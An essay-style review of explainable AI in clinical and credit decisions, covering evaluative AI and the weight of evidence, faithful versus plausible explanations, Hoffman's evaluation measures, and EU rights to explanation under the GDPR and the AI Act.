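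Miller wants decision support to behave like Prudence, and calls this approach evaluative AI. The user would choose which options to examine, and the tool would give evidence for and against each one, without necessarily recommending any. He expects this to reduce overreliance because there would be no recommendation to follow. He also thinks it fits the way experts work, and draws on the same Data/Frame model and account of abduction that Hoffman and his colleagues used. Hoffman's user is puzzled by the AI's output and forms hypotheses about the program, while Miller's user is puzzled by a patient's symptom and forms hypotheses about the disease.

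The clinician would therefore ask "What suggests that this is a nodule, and what suggests that it isn't?" instead of "Why did the program ignore this shadow?" Saliency maps could provide part of the answer if the program drew one for each diagnosis she was considering and showed the evidence for and against it. Grad-CAM's standard maps would not be enough, because they leave out the evidence against a diagnosis.

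One way to put numbers on the evidence is a quantity called the weight of evidence:

weight = log [P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 60 per cent of nodules have blurred edges, compared with 20 per cent of harmless shadows. A blurred edge then has a weight of log 3, or about +1.1 with natural logarithms. If 20 per cent of nodules and 80 per cent of harmless shadows stay the same size for a year, the lack of growth has a weight of log ¼, or about −1.4. The weights can be added if blurred edges and growth are independent both among nodules and among harmless shadows. Here they sum to −0.3, which is slight evidence against a nodule. The clinician can see both weights and may discount the lack of growth if last year's film was poor.

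*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared a tool built on this principle with a version that made recommendations and one that showed only an explanation. People made more accurate decisions with the hypothesis-driven tool and relied less on the AI. But they ignored good evidence from it slightly more often than people with recommendations ignored good advice. For decision-making, this result is more encouraging than anything in the loan experiment. It would still be useful to know whether people benefit from choosing the hypotheses themselves or would do just as well with a printed page of the evidence for every option.

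In the loan experiment, the chat about users' own criteria drew on Miller's idea and did no better than the ordinary guided chat. But those participants had already seen the AI's recommendation, which Miller proposes to leave out, so the experiment is a weak test of his proposal. It does suggest that adding the user's own reasons to a conversation is not enough to undo the influence of a recommendation.

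Developers can already apply the approach to images. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that describes an image in terms of concepts and gives each concept a weight of evidence. The paper demonstrates the tool on possible diagnoses of skin cancer.

When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. The audience had just heard both friends described and had no decision to make, so their answers are weak evidence of what people want at work. In a study by Buçinca and others that Miller cites, making people think harder, for instance by having them decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, slightly reduced overreliance. Participants liked these methods least. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

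### When interaction is worth its cost

In the loan experiment, the guided chat group took 18 minutes longer than the dashboard group to judge the same ten applications, and their decisions were not significantly better. TalkToModel, by contrast, halved the time per question. The difference probably arose because TalkToModel's users already knew what they wanted to find out, whereas participants in the loan experiment had to work out what to ask and view at least two explanations before they could move on.

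A clinician with forty films to read cannot discuss each one with the program. Miller recommends his approach for infrequent decisions with moderate or high stakes, where somebody is accountable and has time to explore. A disputed shadow that might be cancer fits this description, unlike a film on which she and the program agree. A sensible display might therefore show very little by default and open the replay and question tools when she selects part of the image.

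This depends on her knowing when to open them and what to ask. Barbu and colleagues' program suggested follow-up questions, and the GPT-4 chat in the loan experiment displayed five hints on every task. Suggestions help someone who has a vague doubt and cannot put it into words, but not someone who has no doubt. For a failure like the missed oedema at Stanford, a one-sentence printed warning would be more useful than a chat.

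Mueller and colleagues warn that people may explore case after case without reaching a general understanding, and this can happen in conversation too. If the clinician asks only about the film in front of her, she will get accurate answers about each one but may never learn how the program behaves across the hospital. A conversational tool can help if it also accepts questions about groups. When asked which patients over thirty the diabetes model usually gets wrong, TalkToModel searched for patterns in the errors. It found a group of 53 patients, defined by a BMI above 26.95, glucose of 125 or less and other criteria, for whom the model was wrong 62.3 per cent of the time.

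For the X-ray program, the equivalent question would be which films with oedema it misses. To answer it, the hospital would need a collection of local films on which radiologists had already marked the fluid, and it would have to assemble that collection before anyone asked. The hospital could then print the answer on a card for every clinician.

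## Whether an explanation fitted to the user can stay true to the system

At Stanford, one X-ray network missed nearly all cases of oedema. A hospital card about the program there could read "This program cannot detect fluid in the lungs." That is false, because the program detects a few cases, but the card would get clinicians to check for fluid themselves. If an explanation succeeds by its effect on the user, this one seems to succeed. The strongest objection to both the naturalistic and conversational views is that any falsehood with a good effect, or even one that merely pleases people, could count as a good explanation under them.

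A 2019 review by Mueller and colleagues gives the objection some support. They write that a user may prefer a simple and "perhaps even misleading" explanation if it helps her avoid error, which they call an inoculation criterion. Elsewhere, they say that users need inoculating against explanations that are both incomplete and incorrect. To follow both pieces of advice, a developer would have to tell helpful simplifications from harmful ones, and the review gives no rule for doing so.

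Anyone who wants to use a misleading explanation should first check whether a true one of similar length would have the same effect. "This program misses nearly every case of fluid in the lungs" is true, about as short as the false card, and has the same good effect. It also works better when the program does report fluid. A clinician who believed the false card would dismiss the report as a malfunction, while one who had read the true card might look at the film again.

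### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, which depends on what they already expect. A plausible explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. For example, guided backpropagation produced crisp maps that were plausible but failed a test of faithfulness.

People are poor at noticing when a plausible explanation has taught them little. They tend to overrate their understanding of how complex things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone may feel sure she knows how a zip works until she has to describe how the slider locks the teeth together. In their 2021 paper on principles of explanation, Mueller and colleagues warn that more explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving anyone's understanding of it. Gaole He and colleagues suspected that something similar had happened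 to the people who used a chat interface to judge loan applications.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues report in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) that people can correct this overconfidence by putting their understanding into words. A clinician who tries to write down how the program gets from a film to a score will soon find the steps she can't fill in. But writing exposes gaps more reliably than errors, because if she has accepted a complete but false account, she can write it out fluently and become even more confident in it.

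A faithful explanation can also leave people with false beliefs. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people tend to understand an AI system as they would a person, by working out what it believes and wants. They imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall after debris on its camera makes it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. Someone who hears this explanation will conclude that the car "believed" the limit was 50 and "wanted" to drive at that speed. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ehsan and others in which even computer science students read human-like intentions into AI behaviour, especially when the explanation was in ordinary language.

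These assumptions matter because people use them to predict what the system will do next. If the clinician thinks the program highlighted a shadow because it "looked infected", she will expect it to report a similar shadow in the other lung, but the network may have no general concept of infection. Highlighted text has the same problem, since people mark passages for many reasons, such as being important, unclear or easy to forget. Hoffman's concerns about explainable AI include talk of what a machine "pays attention to".

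Jacovi and colleagues do not explicitly include correctness in their definition of an effective explanation. They think it is probably unreasonable to expect an explanation to be both completely faithful and readable, and they point out that people accept explanations from each other without a guarantee of correctness. They judge an explanation by its coherence, meaning that the user's resulting idea of the system doesn't conflict with what the system does in other cases. Jacovi and colleagues think explanation should ideally be interactive, so that a user who finds a conflict can revise her idea and try again.

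Coherence is a stricter test than whether the user likes an explanation, but it depends on how hard someone looks for conflicts. Jacovi and colleagues describe this effort as a budget and leave its size to society or regulators. The choice of test cases also matters, since testing a thousand similar films might never reveal a false belief that one unusual film would expose.

### Satisfaction is only one measure

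The naturalistic reply to the objection is that an explanation must do more than please the user. Hoffman and colleagues propose separate measures for the explanation's goodness, the user's satisfaction, her mental model, her trust, and how well she and the system perform together. They hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations improve mental models, which then improve performance and make trust more appropriate. Their 2018 paper and its journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), also cover the user's curiosity, because an explanation that overwhelms her or leaves no room for questions can stop her from looking further.

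An explanation's goodness is easy to confuse with users' satisfaction. Researchers who did not build the system judge the goodness of the explanation itself, using a checklist. Satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system after working with it.

The measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the pneumonia program relies almost entirely on a metal marker that staff place on X-rays taken at the bedside. Patients too ill to leave their beds have pneumonia more often than others, so the marker predicts the disease fairly well in this hospital. But the program prints "Reported because of a hazy shadow in the lung" under every positive result.

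| Measure | How researchers assess it | Result for the misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness | Independent judges rate features such as clarity | High, if they see only the sentence |
| Satisfaction | The clinician rates how well she feels she understands the program | 5 out of 5 |
| Mental model | She predicts the program's output for new films | 18 of 20 right on ordinary films, but 3 of 20 on films with only a marker or only a shadow |
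| Performance | Researchers count the correct diagnoses she makes with the program | Good here, but poor in a hospital that puts markers on every film |
| Trust | Researchers compare her reliance on the program with its accuracy | Too high on films where the marker is misleading |

The framework can therefore expose the false sentence if the researchers include films that separate markers from shadows. On ordinary films, the clinician's prediction score of 90 per cent would suggest that she understood the program. Researchers would think to separate the two only if they already suspected that the marker mattered, which they might learn from a heat map or by erasing markers and rerunning the films. Someone usually has to examine the model before user tests can catch a misleading explanation.

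The team's own criteria allow for this. Hoffman puts "veridicality or fidelity" first among the criteria for a good explanation and lists whether it "instills trust" separately, under user satisfaction.

The evidence for the satisfaction scale does not show that users can detect falsehoods. Hoffman and colleagues asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, a difference the researchers call marginally significant. But the bad explanations were sparse and included irrelevant details and some incorrect statements, so the volunteers may have disliked them without noticing the errors. A better test would use explanations that were clear, detailed and wrong.

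The objection is especially strong against Hoffman and colleagues' suggestion that perhaps the most powerful way to evaluate a system in use is to see how easily people can be persuaded to adopt it. They acknowledge that many users may be willing to adopt a system with shallow explanations. The clinician in the invented case would happily adopt the pneumonia program, but she would be less keen if it printed the truth about the marker.

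Performance can mislead researchers too. Hoffman and colleagues cite work by Berry and Broadbent in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. They therefore recommend testing mental models in more than one way. For example, the clinician could predict the program's output, say how confident she is and explain her prediction. If she wrote "no shadow, so no pneumonia" beside a film with a marker, researchers would learn more than from a wrong prediction alone.

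The measure of trust differs most from simple approval, because a good explanation may reduce trust. Mueller and colleagues count justified mistrust as a good outcome, since it lets people decide which tasks to do themselves. If the program printed "Reported mainly because of the marker", the explanation would succeed by leading the clinician to stop relying on the program.

True explanations can also increase trust too much. The 2019 review quotes a study by Dzindolet and others, which found that people trusted and relied on a decision aid more when they knew why it might make mistakes, even if that trust was unwarranted. Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring trust repeatedly. A user may move from caution to justified trust, lose all confidence after one bizarre error, and regain some of it by exploring further, so the result of a single questionnaire can depend on when she answers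 it.

### People who cannot question the system

A clinician who sees hundreds of X-rays may eventually notice that an explanation was wrong, but someone refused credit usually sees only one decision and has little chance of finding out.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union from 27 February 2025, concerned a woman in this position. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but resisted giving further details, which it considered a trade secret. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very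 good, which contradicted the decision she wanted to challenge.

The Court held that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A plausible but false account would therefore not be enough. The company must also make the explanation concise and intelligible, however complex its system is. It cannot satisfy this requirement by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation.

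The Court also said that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. The lender that subtracts twice an applicant's debts from her income might say, "We would have approved you if your debts had been 10,000 instead of 20,000." The applicant can understand this immediately, and an investigator can check it by changing one number and running the rule again. It also helps people give their point of view and contest the decision, which is the purpose the Court identified.

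An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that the company also disclose its formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after the woman's assessment, so that she could check its account. The Court of Justice set a more general standard. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The person can then receive a simple explanation while someone with greater access checks whether it is true.

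This GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can also cover decisions in which a person took part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, and the decision significantly affects someone. That person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

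Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*National Law Review*, July 2026) reported that an amendment had moved the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from most of those duties but depends on the same definition of a high-risk system, so lenders may dispute whether borrowers can use Article 86 before the later dates.

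### Why an exchange needs a record

A lender can satisfy both of these rights in writing, without a chatbot. A court may prefer this, because a judge has to establish what the lender told the borrower and whether it was true. If a chatbot words every answer afresh, the lender would have to keep the transcript, the model version and the computed result behind each reply.

Adapting an explanation to the user could be a fault when the user is an auditor, who needs comparable answers about thousands of decisions. An auditor who wants to know whether applicants' sex affects their scores should not get a different analysis because she seemed confused or worded her question differently.

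Borrowers can also mistake adaptation for unfairness. Suppose a lender uses the same rule to refuse two women with the same income and debts. It tells one about her debts, because she asked what she could pay off, and the other about her income, because she is considering a new job. Both explanations are true, but if the women compare them, they may suspect that the lender judged them differently. A fixed record of their data, their scores and the rule would show that it did not.

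An exchange therefore needs a record that it can be checked against. The record alone is enough for some people, such as an auditor who can analyse it. It is less useful to a borrower who misreads her letter or asks a question the lender did not foresee, like the applicant who asked why her sister had got a loan.

Researchers can measure how many borrowers understand a refusal letter, but a regulator would still have to decide, as a matter of policy, whether 80 per cent is enough. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish a measurement from the threshold that makes a result acceptable. They say a surgeon who treats carpal tunnel syndrome might be in trouble with a success rate below 90 per cent, whereas people would think a 90 per cent rate miraculous for a spinal surgeon.

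### Explanation through other people

A borrower who cannot question a credit-scoring system may be able to question a loan officer, and a patient can ask her doctor why the hospital ordered another scan. The loan officer and the doctor can adapt an explanation to the person in front of them, and they can look up facts in a system that the person may not see. Mueller and colleagues list the user's ability to explain the system to other people as one sign of a successful explanation, and giving such explanations is part of a loan officer's job.

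In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that employers should keep the whole organisation "in the loop", not just individual users. He draws on case studies of predictive maintenance, in which AI helps staff decide when equipment needs attention. He describes specialists interpreting the system's output together, adapting how they work and refining the rules for improving the system. A hospital could similarly bring together a radiologist who has noticed odd results on bedside films, a technician who knows about the markers and a developer who can test the program without them, since each might miss the fault alone.

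Herrmann presents his cases as possible ways of organising work and does not test whether they improve explanations. He also gives reasons to expect difficulties. Everyday practice follows management's rules only in part, and staff develop their own conventions, often through informal conversation. A rule of thumb such as "ignore it on bedside films" may spread through a department faster than an official notice, and staff may still follow it long after the developer has fixed the program.

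An intermediary can make a false explanation more convincing because she can answer people's questions about it. If a loan officer wrongly believes that the system penalises people for moving house, she may advise dozens of applicants not to move. They would probably still rate her well in a satisfaction survey, since she is patient and explains things clearly.

Employers can test for this before a loan officer meets any applicants. One method that Hoffman and colleagues list is to have people look for errors in an explanation. A lender could give its loan officers several accounts of its scoring rule, one of which mentions moving house, and ask them what is wrong. It could also compare a sample of the officers' conversations with the scores, if it had kept records of both.
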